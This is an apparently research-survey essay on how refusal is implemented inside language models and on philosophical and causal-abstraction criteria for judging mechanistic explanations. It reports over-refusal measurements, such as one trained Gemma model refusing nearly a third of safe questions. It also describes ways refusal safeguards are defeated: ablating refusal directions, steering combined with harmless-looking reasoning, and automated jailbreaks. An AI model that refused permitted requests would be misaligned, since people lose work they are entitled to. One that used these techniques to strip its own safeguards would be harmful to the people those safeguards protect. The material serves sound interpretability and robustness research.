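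Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) provide better evidence in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They gave 1,946 prompts to four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in replies in all four models, which would not have happened if the models had decided whether to refuse before they began to reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with the chain fixed was 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, although this model refused so often that its replies varied little even when the chain was not fixed.

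The five chains for a prompt all start from identical activations, so when one ends in refusal and another in compliance, the difference must have arisen during generation. No direction measured at the end of the prompt can distinguish them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had somewhat more success with ablation. Removing a direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, and they show a coherent example from GPT-OSS-20B. The method was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. They used different prompts and a graded compliance score, so their results are not directly comparable with the 4%. But that figure describes one vector under one test, so it shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the model.

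### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes three directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A harmfulness direction captures how harmful the request seems before any reasoning, and a mismatch direction captures whether the reasoning fits the prompt. The third, an ordinary refusal direction, separated the two groups of prompts best but was the least effective for controlling the model, because steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly.

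Steering along the mismatch direction changed how far the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering one way made it comply almost immediately, while steering the other way made its reasoning self-doubting and repetitive. When the researchers also gave the model harmless-looking reasoning during steering, it complied with harmful requests that it had refused under either intervention alone. They conclude that refusal comes from an early detection of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines which of the two prevails.

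The 120B study agrees with the work on GPT-OSS-20B that an ordinary refusal direction is a poor way to control these models, but their explanations differ. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the failure to refusal being spread across the reasoning, while the 120B study proposes a few interacting parts.

The 4% result does not distinguish between these explanations. If an early harm signal and the written reasoning can each produce refusal, then removing only one does not stop it, as with redundant heads, even though the mechanism has only two parts. The two studies also used models of different sizes, so both explanations could be correct.

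### Three training methods compared

Developers can change a model's training more easily than its architecture, so it is useful to know whether training determines where refusal is located. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction seems to be largely a product of chat training. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same harmful-minus-harmless contrast in the base model and got a direction whose cosine similarity with the final model's was only 0.155. This result is compatible with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing attention heads, if training connects those heads to a new direction.

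*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods on three base models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a written justification before each reply. ORPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers screened each trained model for its most influential layers and heads, then patched each one separately to measure its effect on refusal.

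| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One late attention head dominates, and it works against refusal | One late MLP dominates | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects across components | A few MLPs matter, some for refusal and some against | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3 8B | MLPs dominate | MLPs dominate, one of them strongly against refusal | MLPs dominate |

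Both the training method and the base model appear to matter. The refusal directions are more consistent across model families. In all three, SFT and ORPO produced directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by reasoning-augmented training.

Gemma's behaviour also varied with the training method. After SFT, it gave harmful answers 31% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised versions, compared with 7.9% after reasoning-augmented training and 0% after ORPO. But the ORPO model also refused 31.6% of the safe questions in *XSTest*, while the reasoning-augmented model refused 0.8%. A single refusal rate would not show that the models refuse under different conditions.

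The comparison is not fully controlled. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers trained it on 11,179 prompts, whereas SFT used 20,000, most of them harmless. This difference could account for some of the extra refusals. The same ORPO version of Gemma also gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts when the researchers ran it twice under matched settings. Several training runs per method would help separate the method's effect on the results in the table from chance. The researchers also patched only components that had passed the screening, so "similar effects across components" applies only to that selected group.

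Their steering results show that the place where patching has the largest effect is not always the best place to intervene. In the reasoning-augmented Gemma model, steering at the five layers with the strongest refusal direction reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the five layers with the largest patching effects. Steering single heads worked badly in Llama and Gemma, and in Llama even steering whole layers quickly ruined accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

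### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few attention heads, developers might make it more robust by training other heads to contribute to it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested how concentrated refusal was in four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each harmful prompt, they ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and silenced the top ones. In their example, silencing 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The ranking ignores the sign of the output, so it can also pick heads that push against refusal, like the one in OLMo-3.

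They then retrained the models with attention-head dropout. At each training step on harmful requests, each head had a 50% chance of being switched off, and the outputs of the remaining heads were doubled to keep the average size the same. All heads stayed on for harmless requests.

Suppose refusal needs three particular heads working together, and dropout turns each one off half the time. All three are on only one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%), so the model usually fails to refuse and training changes it. If any one of the three is enough, at least one is on 87.5% of the time. Dropout therefore favors heads that can replace one another. A mechanism that needed all of a hundred heads would also be distributed, but without backups it would break as soon as one head failed.

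As Huang and colleagues silenced more heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly in the retrained models than they had before retraining. Four automated jailbreak methods also succeeded far less often. Their success rates fell from between 38% and 100% to 2% or less in Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Qwen model. Qwen2 improved too, but one method still succeeded 21% of the time. Refusal of harmless requests barely changed, and most scores on general tests fell by no more than a point or two.

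These results show that training can change how many heads refusal depends on within a single architecture. It is less clear why the retrained models resist jailbreaks, because Huang and colleagues compare them with the originals, which had not received the extra safety training. Some of the improvement may come from that training and not from dropout. Retraining the originals on the same data with every head left on would separate the two effects.

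### Spreading refusal over more tokens

Refusal can also be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues, whose work inspired the head-dropout method, argued that safety training mostly affects these tokens. A model with this weakness may continue with harmful content once it is past the point where a refusal would normally start. They proposed adding training examples to extend the effect of safety training to later tokens.

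Whether a reasoning model refuses can depend on the first sentence of its chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues took chains of thought from prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, cut each chain after successive sentences, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the pattern may have come from DeepSeek-R1.

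In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome usually developed more gradually. This model had learned to reason about safety policies, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, where a judge scored its answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to produce what looks like deliberation without its full function. However, the models also differ in size and architecture, and the test used 32 prompts per model, chosen because their outcomes varied. Training is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

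### A fact about refusal or about a trained model?

The mechanism behind refusal varies too much between models for one level of description to fit them all. A single activation direction controls refusal well in many chat models, but in GPT-OSS the written reasoning also matters. Training with head dropout also changes which level fits, even though the architecture is the same and the task is much the same. The right level therefore depends on how a particular model was trained and is not a fact about refusal in general.

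Describing refusal as a disposition avoids some of this variation because it doesn't specify the mechanism. Two models can both be disposed to refuse harmful requests even if one relies on attention heads and the other on MLPs. But the description has to be loose to cover both. The conditions for refusal, when stated precisely enough to predict what a model will do, also differ between models, as they did for OLMo-3 and Llama on requests with bad intent and for the three versions of Gemma on safe questions.

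It is also possible that training does not produce refusal as a separate mechanism. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update on models of about 9 billion parameters, reports two nearly perpendicular directions for two categories of harm. It tentatively favours the view that training fuses refusal with related concepts such as helpfulness and safety, but acknowledges that it cannot yet show that the two directions have different causes. If this view is right, the boundaries of the mechanism will also depend on which concepts the training data happened to combine.

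Researchers who make a claim about the right level should therefore specify the model, its training and the kind of request. Anyone who relies on such a claim, for instance to decide which activations to monitor, would need to test it again after fine-tuning, even if the model still refuses just as often.

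## Philosophical arguments about levels of mechanism

Biologists can explain how a worm backs away from a touch on the head by describing its muscles, its neurons, or the ions that cross a neuron's membrane. Philosophers of science have long argued about what makes one such description better than another, and much of that argument also applies to refusal in chat models.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

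In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. For example, one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, changing its voltage. A description of a mechanism is incomplete if it leaves out how one step leads to the next.

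By this standard, a refusal direction is only part of a mechanism. It describes a state between the request and the reply, but not what puts the model into that state or how later layers turn it into an apology. The experiments on heads and edges identify some of these steps.

The philosopher William Bechtel and his co-authors described how scientists look for mechanisms, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies their approach to neural networks. In this approach, decomposition splits a task into smaller tasks, and localisation assigns each of these to a part. One can succeed without the other. In a study of Gemma 2B, Tan split refusal into plausible stages, from reading the harmful word to writing the reply, but could not assign them to a few components that worked across varied prompts.

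The parts of a mechanism can have mechanisms of their own. A neuron is part of the worm's mechanism for backing away, and ion channels are part of the neuron's mechanism for firing. Similarly, an attention head is part of a model, and it has one calculation that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. Rabiza notes that researchers stop dividing mechanisms into smaller parts when more detail no longer serves their purposes, which is usually well above basic physics.

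### Marr's levels are kinds of question

The neuroscientist David Marr used "level" to mean a question about a system, and his three levels are three questions about the same system, whereas levels of mechanism relate parts to wholes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to neural networks, and the scheme extends easily to refusal.

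| Marr's level | Question | Answer for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the system doing, and why? | Declining requests whose answers would help someone cause harm, and answering the rest |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Detecting harm, carrying the result to the end of the prompt, and raising the score of an apology |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

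Accounts based on directions and those based on attention heads both mainly describe a mechanism at Marr's algorithmic level, so his scheme gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A behavioural description is closer to the computational level. Siegel and Craver argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that such descriptions can explain some things but not others. Suppose someone heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon pops. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely.

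The same is true of the rule that Llama 2 refuses requests containing words like "killing". The rule can explain why the model refused a particular question about a Python process, but we have to look inside the model to explain why it follows the rule.

### Is a direction a part?

Unlike an attention head, a direction has no weights of its own and no definite place in the network, and many heads may write along it. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook expect the working parts of a trained network to include distributed structures such as circuits and "representational subspaces". These could include directions, since a direction is a one-dimensional subspace.

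A direction is a fixed line in activation space and does nothing by itself. How far the activation at a given layer and token extends along that line varies between requests. It is therefore more accurate to treat the residual stream at that layer and token as the part, and the distance along the line as a state of that part.

Biologists often use states like this, such as a neuron's membrane voltage. Many ion channels contribute to the voltage, so it doesn't belong to any single channel, and other channels open in response to it. Similarly, many attention heads contribute to the activation along the refusal direction, and later layers respond to it.

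Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) explain in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that a part cannot cause the activity of the whole it belongs to, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. Attention heads do cause activation along the direction to rise, so the heads and that activation are successive stages of one process rather than a lower and a higher level of mechanism. An explanation can therefore include both without conflict.

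### Craver's test for a working part

A worm has many parts that play no role in backing away. To separate these from the working parts, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Something passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a part of the system.
2. Some change to the part's activity changes what the system does.
3. Some change to what the system does changes the part's activity.

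This test is meant to detect what philosophers call constitutive relevance. A touch-sensitive neuron in the worm's head seems to pass. If researchers disable the neuron, the worm fails to back away, and if they touch the worm to make it back away, the neuron fires.

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and others objected to the third condition. Craver had relied on James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, which changes one thing and affects a second only through the first. To meet this standard, a researcher would have to change the whole without directly changing any of its parts, which is impossible. For example, nobody can switch a model from complying to refusing while leaving every activation as it was, so that any later change in the heads comes only from the refusal.

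Craver and his co-authors revised the test in response. They treat the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as a touch and a retreat, so that nobody has to intervene on the whole. For refusal, the input is a harmful request and the output is a refusal. Four results are together enough to show that something is a working part:

- **Blocking:** when researchers supply the input but suppress the part, the output changes or disappears.
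- **Stimulation:** when they activate the part directly, the output appears.
- **Observation:** when they supply the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity.
- **Matching:** the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the observed activity, and in an overlapping range.

The matching condition exists because extreme stimulation can make a part have effects that it never has otherwise. Researchers can kill the worm's touch neuron by stimulating it hard enough. Brushing the worm's head with a hair also makes the neuron fire but never kills it, so the neuron's death under extreme stimulation doesn't show what a touch normally does.

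### Heads and directions under the test

Experiments described earlier can be set against these conditions. The heads here are the six that Arditi and Obeso identified in Llama 2 7B.

| Condition | Six heads | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Failed: the model still refused strongly | Passed: refusal fell from 95% to 1% in Llama 3 8B |
| Stimulation | Partial refusal at normal strength, full refusal at double strength | Passed: models refused harmless requests |
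| Observation | Researchers found the heads by comparing harmful and harmless runs | Researchers built the vector by comparing harmful and harmless runs |
| Matching | Met only for the partial refusal | Uncertain |

The failed blocking experiment does not show that the six heads are irrelevant. Craver and colleagues compare such cases to having two kidneys. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over and the body goes on regulating its fluids, but the removed kidney was still a working part. For this reason, they offer the test only as a sufficient condition for relevance.

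Researchers have thoroughly carried out the blocking and stimulation half of the test on the direction. They have used observation mostly to find the direction rather than to test it. Because the direction is built from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, those requests are bound to differ along it. A more independent check would be to measure whether activation along it rises when the model refuses new kinds of request.

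The direction for false refusals in Gemma-2-9B had little in common with the usual refusal direction, so the usual direction may play little part in false refusals.

Matching is also doubtful because removing the vector sets its amount to zero at every layer, which may be far from anything the model does on its own. Adding the vector at full length, by contrast, produces an amount that is normal for harmful requests.

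The answer also depends on the phenomenon being explained, because a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. Tan's eight heads are good candidates for a mechanism for refusing prompts that end in a harmful word, but poor candidates for one for refusing harmful requests in general.

### What the revised test leaves out

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revision treats a working part as only an intermediate cause between input and output, so the test no longer identifies a special relation between parts and wholes. This objection matters little for refusal, where researchers mainly want to know what carries the effect of the request to the reply.

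Their more important criticism is that passing the test shows that something is a working part, but failing it doesn't show that it isn't. A researcher can therefore use the test to add attention heads to a list, but not to remove any or to show that the list is complete.

In another constructed case, a part passes the test even though it never carries a signal from input to output. The input affects the part under one background condition and the part affects the output under others, but both never happen under the same condition. Refusal researchers could wrongly pass a direction this way if they observed it with a system prompt and stimulated it without one.

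The remedy is to hold the background fixed, block the other routes, and check whether the input still affects the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu came close to this when they disabled a circuit in Qwen2.5 7B and recovered most of the lost effect by restoring only the activation along the refusal direction.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they call No De-Coupling. On this theory, a set of parts constitutes a phenomenon only if every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set. The set must contain no superfluous parts, and this link between causes and parts must still hold as researchers discover more causes.

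The six Llama 2 heads would not count as a complete set under the theory. They are in layers 5 to 10, and a vector added at layer 14 can make the model refuse without changing their outputs. Researchers can therefore use the theory to show that a list is incomplete, which they cannot do with the revised test. But they can never confirm that a list is complete, because someone may always find another cause.

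Another problem is that badly chosen parts can pass Craver's original test. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines dividing a neuron into four chunks along its length. Changing a chunk can change the neuron's output, and stimulating the neuron changes the chunk, so each chunk passes, although no biologist would explain a neuron this way.

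The problem is worse for directions because there are infinitely many of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal. Blocking or stimulating these directions cannot by itself show which of them, if any, the model uses as a unit.

### How specific should a cause be?

Woodward's interventionist account of causation has the same difficulty. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. A refusal then has causes at every level, and we need a way to choose among them.

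One criterion is proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed and Woodward adapted. A proportional cause includes just enough detail to account for the effect. Yablo's example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, the proportional explanation is that the card was red. "The card was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and "the card was coloured" is too general, because it would not have pecked at a blue one.

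Tan's measurements on Gemma 2B suggest a similar example for refusal. The model refused clearly once the activation along the refusal direction reached about 6. It was normally about 11 on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones. Suppose that ten heads produce this difference by adding 0.7 each, and compare three explanations of a refusal:

- *One particular head added 0.7.* This is too specific. Without that head, the activation would have been 10.3 and the model would still have refused. At least eight of the ten heads would have to fall silent to bring it below 6 (11 − 8 × 0.7 = 5.4).
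- *The whole model produced the refusal.* This is too general. The whole model also produces cake recipes, so the explanation leaves out what was different this time.
- *The activation along the direction was above 6.* This is proportional. In this simplified model, refusal happens when the statement is true and not when it is false.

The third explanation would be too specific for a model like GPT-OSS-20B if the model's written reasoning can also cause a refusal while the activation is low. The proportional level may therefore differ between models.

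Researchers can test proportionality, and Marshall and colleagues in effect did so in Llama 3 8B when they fixed the activations' component along their vector. At normal values of that component, the type of prompt still made some difference, so the component left out some detail that mattered.

Stability is another criterion. A causal relation is more stable if it holds under a wider range of background conditions. The effect of removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B is not very stable, because it depends heavily on the system prompt.

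Woodward also uses "specificity" in a technical sense, for how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's tuning dial is more specific in this sense than its on-off switch. Vu and Nguyen's rotations are more specific than removal, because different angles produced different kinds of reply.

These criteria can favour different causes for different effects. At high strength, any of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues studied made Gemma refuse nearly everything, so the choice of direction hardly matters for explaining whether the steered model refused. But to explain why the model cited its own limits rather than the harm, we need to know which direction they added.

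### Do these criteria fix a level?

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that proportionality does not favor high-level explanations, because interventionists allow almost anything with two possible values to count as a variable. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed above 30. "It was going over 30" seems more proportional than "it was going 50." But a variable whose only values are exactly 50 mph and exactly 20 mph fits the effect just as well, because switching between them also switches between a crash and no crash.

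The objection applies to refusal too. A variable with the values 11 and 4 accounts for refusal as well as one with the values "above 6" and "not above 6", and so does a variable whose two values are the complete outputs of all ten heads on the bomb prompt and on the cake prompt. Activation patching compares this kind of pair, so a successful patch does not show that the researcher has described the cause at the right level.

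Franklin-Hall argues that requiring a variable's values to cover every possibility would overcorrect and favour nearly empty explanations. For refusal, this requirement might favour "the model was in some state that leads to refusal", which covers every case without explaining any of them. She also argues that balancing coverage against stability still fails to favour the explanations that scientists actually give.

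Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism does favour moderately abstract explanations, because they strike the right balance between specificity and generality. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) defends several criteria for choosing variables within a broadly interventionist approach. Franklin-Hall's own proposal, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, counts detail against an explanation and stability in its favour, so the best explanation makes the event as stable as possible for the least detail.

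Refusal researchers can avoid part of the problem without settling this debate. They can name the candidates in advance, such as a direction, a list of attention heads and a behavioural rule, and vary each over its normal range instead of between two chosen values. This would show which of these candidates is best, though there might be a better one they didn't consider.

### One decomposition or many?

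Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide a system in different ways. On this view, feature splitting is not necessarily a failure. A small sparse autoencoder and a large one may divide the same activations differently, as a road atlas and a street map describe the same city differently. A latent that has no effect on the model would still be a mistake in either autoencoder.

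Other interpretability researchers hope to find the one true decomposition of a network. In one version of this idea, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. They count a proposed explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation in which the network matches forbidden words and one in which it assesses harm could therefore predict the same refusals but differ in faithfulness.

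By this definition, a single direction is a very partial explanation, since it predicts only one of the thousands of numbers at each position. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the precision people need depends on their goals. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering, while guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a precise one.

This brings the two sides closer, because a pluralist can agree that some accounts of a model's internal steps are false, and a believer in one decomposition can accept summaries of it at different resolutions. They still disagree about competing decompositions when neither is a more detailed version of the other. For example, researchers could describe the same refusal cone with different sets of vectors. A pluralist could use whichever set was helpful, while a believer in one decomposition would ask which set, if any, the model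 actually uses.

### The charge of reductionism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) criticize mechanistic interpretability as reductionist and argue against trying to explain networks from small parts. Their worry is reasonable, since even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the field, point out that researchers can already inspect every weight and operation in a network and still do not understand it.

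Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms need not be small. Mechanisms exist at many levels, and lower-level ones are not more real or important. An activation's component along a refusal direction can belong to a mechanism even if dozens of attention heads contribute to it.

Studying small parts of a network is sometimes useful too. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

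The reply answers the objection to mechanistic explanation in general, but it doesn't show that any particular search for small parts will succeed. If Hendrycks and Hiscott's critics count directions as mechanisms, the dispute is then about which level of description is most useful, and experiments can help settle that.

Mechanists also have to explain why they stop at a particular level. Franklin-Hall asks why, if looking inside a system improves an explanation, looking inside its parts would not improve it further. Proportionality suggests stopping when more detail would not help predict the outcome. In the ten-head example, once we know the heads' total contribution along the direction, knowing each head's share does not help us predict refusal. This holds only if the total determines whether the model refuses, which researchers have to check in each model.

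### Can a level be wrong for a purpose?

A pluralist can still reject some levels of description. Williams and colleagues judge decompositions by their usefulness, and a description can clearly fail that standard once we specify the model, the purpose and the kind of request. For example, silencing the six heads is a bad way to stop Llama 2 from refusing.

That failure is evidence only against those six heads, since a different set might have worked. Results for directions also depend on which one is tested. When Joad and colleagues removed two WildGuard directions from Gemma, removing one overturned almost no refusals, while removing the other overturned most of them. Anyone who had tested only the first might have wrongly concluded that directions were the wrong level.

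To rule out a whole level, researchers need an argument that covers every unit at that level. Yamaguchi and colleagues' work on reasoning models provides one for measurements taken at the end of the prompt. Chains of thought with the same starting activations can end differently, so no direction, head or circuit measured at that point could predict the outcome of a particular chain. Measurements taken later, during the reasoning, might still predict it.

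A similar argument shows that a purely behavioural description is not enough to tell whether refusal would survive tampering with a model's activations. Two models could give the same reply to every request but differ once someone removes a direction from their activations.

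## Causal abstraction: a formal test of whether a description fits a network

The philosophical criteria rely heavily on judgement, and causal abstraction replaces some of it with an equation. Researchers describe the network as a small causal model, state which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the model, and check whether the two respond alike to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability because it can express activation patching, ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering in one language.

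### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has a set of variables and a mechanism for each one. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the remaining variables in order. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms depend on its weights.

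Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a much smaller model as an example. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

C is 1 when the two pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or both are mismatched. Psychologists use this task to study abstract reasoning. Chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not.

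A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1, it no longer responds to A₃ and A₄, and C depends only on the first pair. Other interventions change only part of what a mechanism produces. For example, fixing the tens digit of a number at 2 turns 374 into 324. Fixing an activation's component along a refusal direction is this kind of intervention, because the network still computes the rest of the activation.

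Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat such partial interventions as acting on separate variables only if they behave like hard ones. The order must not matter when they target different variables, and the later one must win when they target the same variable. Removing components along two different directions meets this standard if the directions are at right angles, but not if they overlap. For example, removing the component of the activation (5, 0) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0), and removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the first removal gives (3.2, −2.4) and the second gives (0, −2.4). Most of Joad and colleagues' category directions overlap, so removing them one by one does not switch off separate variables.

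### When a description matches a network

Call the network L, for low-level, and the description H, for high-level. We need two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the description. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the description. H is an exact transformation of L if the following holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

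τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

For a description to fit a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the description's terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the description with it.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) illustrates this with an example from earlier work, in which 99 people vote on a petition that needs more than 49 votes. The high-level model divides them into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group. If an intervention makes exactly 20 people in the first group vote yes, ω maps this to setting that group's count to 20. Both models then give the same outcome, whichever 20 people those are.

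A description that recorded only which groups had a majority would fail because it would treat yes votes of 17, 17 and 0 the same as 33, 33 and 0. The petition passes only in the second case.

### Grouping units and rotating activations

The voting example is a constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups do not overlap, and a map assigns a high-level value to each state of a group. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such alignment consists of three steps: ignoring some variables, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that make no difference. They connect the last step to Yablo's pigeon, for which scarlet and crimson both count as red.

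Grouping is often not enough for neural networks, because one unit may carry parts of several variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The hidden units Y₁ and Y₂ hold the inputs after a rotation by 20°:

| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Hidden units (Y₁, Y₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.94, −0.34) | 0 |
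| (0, 1) | (0.34, 0.94) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.28, 0.60) | 1 |

Suppose we take the first row and try to change X₂ to 1 by copying Y₂ from the second row. The hidden units become (0.94, 0.94), which matches no row of the table, and the output stays at 0. If we instead rotate the activations back, copy the second coordinate and reapply the rotation, we get (1.28, 0.60) and the correct output of 1.

A description is an abstraction under translation if it becomes a constructive abstraction once we re-express the low-level variables reversibly, for example by a rotation. The re-expression and the grouping together form the alignment map, which matches each high-level variable to what represents it in the network.

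### Interchange interventions

Nobody can try every possible state of a hidden layer, so researchers usually test an alignment with states that the network actually produces. They choose a base input and a source input, and use activation patching to copy the part that stands for some variable from the source run into the base run. They then make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree:

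IIA = swaps with matching outputs ÷ swaps tried

When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the description predicts the right output.

Lorenz and Tull note that passing every interchange intervention is a weaker requirement than constructive abstraction, which they define over every state of a group, including states that no input produces.

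### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network that carries out the same-or-different task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair is above zero. Let a = h₁ + h₂, which is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and let b = h₃ + h₄ for the other two. The second hidden layer then holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives:

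y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

An output of 0 means that the pairs have the same relation, and anything above 0 means that they do not.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two weights must be negative, though their minus signs are easy to lose in print. If both were +0.99, the last row would wrongly give y = 1.98. In *Causal Abstraction*, the output formula for a larger version of the network also subtracts both terms.

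The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, with the value 1 if they are equal, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. The second hidden layer stands for nothing. To test B₁, take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

| Run | First hidden layer | y | C in the network | B₁, B₂ and C in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
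| Base with B₁ from the source | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The network and the description give the same result. This is a demanding test because neither input gives C = 1 when run normally, so a swap that only copied the source's answer would have failed.

The fit has limits even in this small case. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 5, the map classifies the first pair as the same, but a is 10 and the network treats the pair as different. No input can produce this state, so the description fits only if the map leaves such states undefined. The network also gives the wrong answer for some larger inputs. For (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are different, but y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. We have shown that the description fits for inputs of 0 and 1, but not that it fits for other numbers.

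### Learning the rotation

Researchers rarely find such groups in trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a search for groups of units that stood for B₁ and B₂ failed in a network that had learned the same task, but that rotating a hidden layer revealed both variables.

The method that finds such rotations is distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. It works as follows:

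1. Researchers write down a high-level model and choose a hidden layer, along with the number of dimensions, k, that should stand for a variable.
2. They run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
3. They replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
4. They compare the output with what the high-level model predicts for the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

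Only the alignment changes, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. In practice, researchers do not need the whole rotation. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only the k directions that matter. The original method requires researchers to search for the right k manually, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns k along with the rotation.

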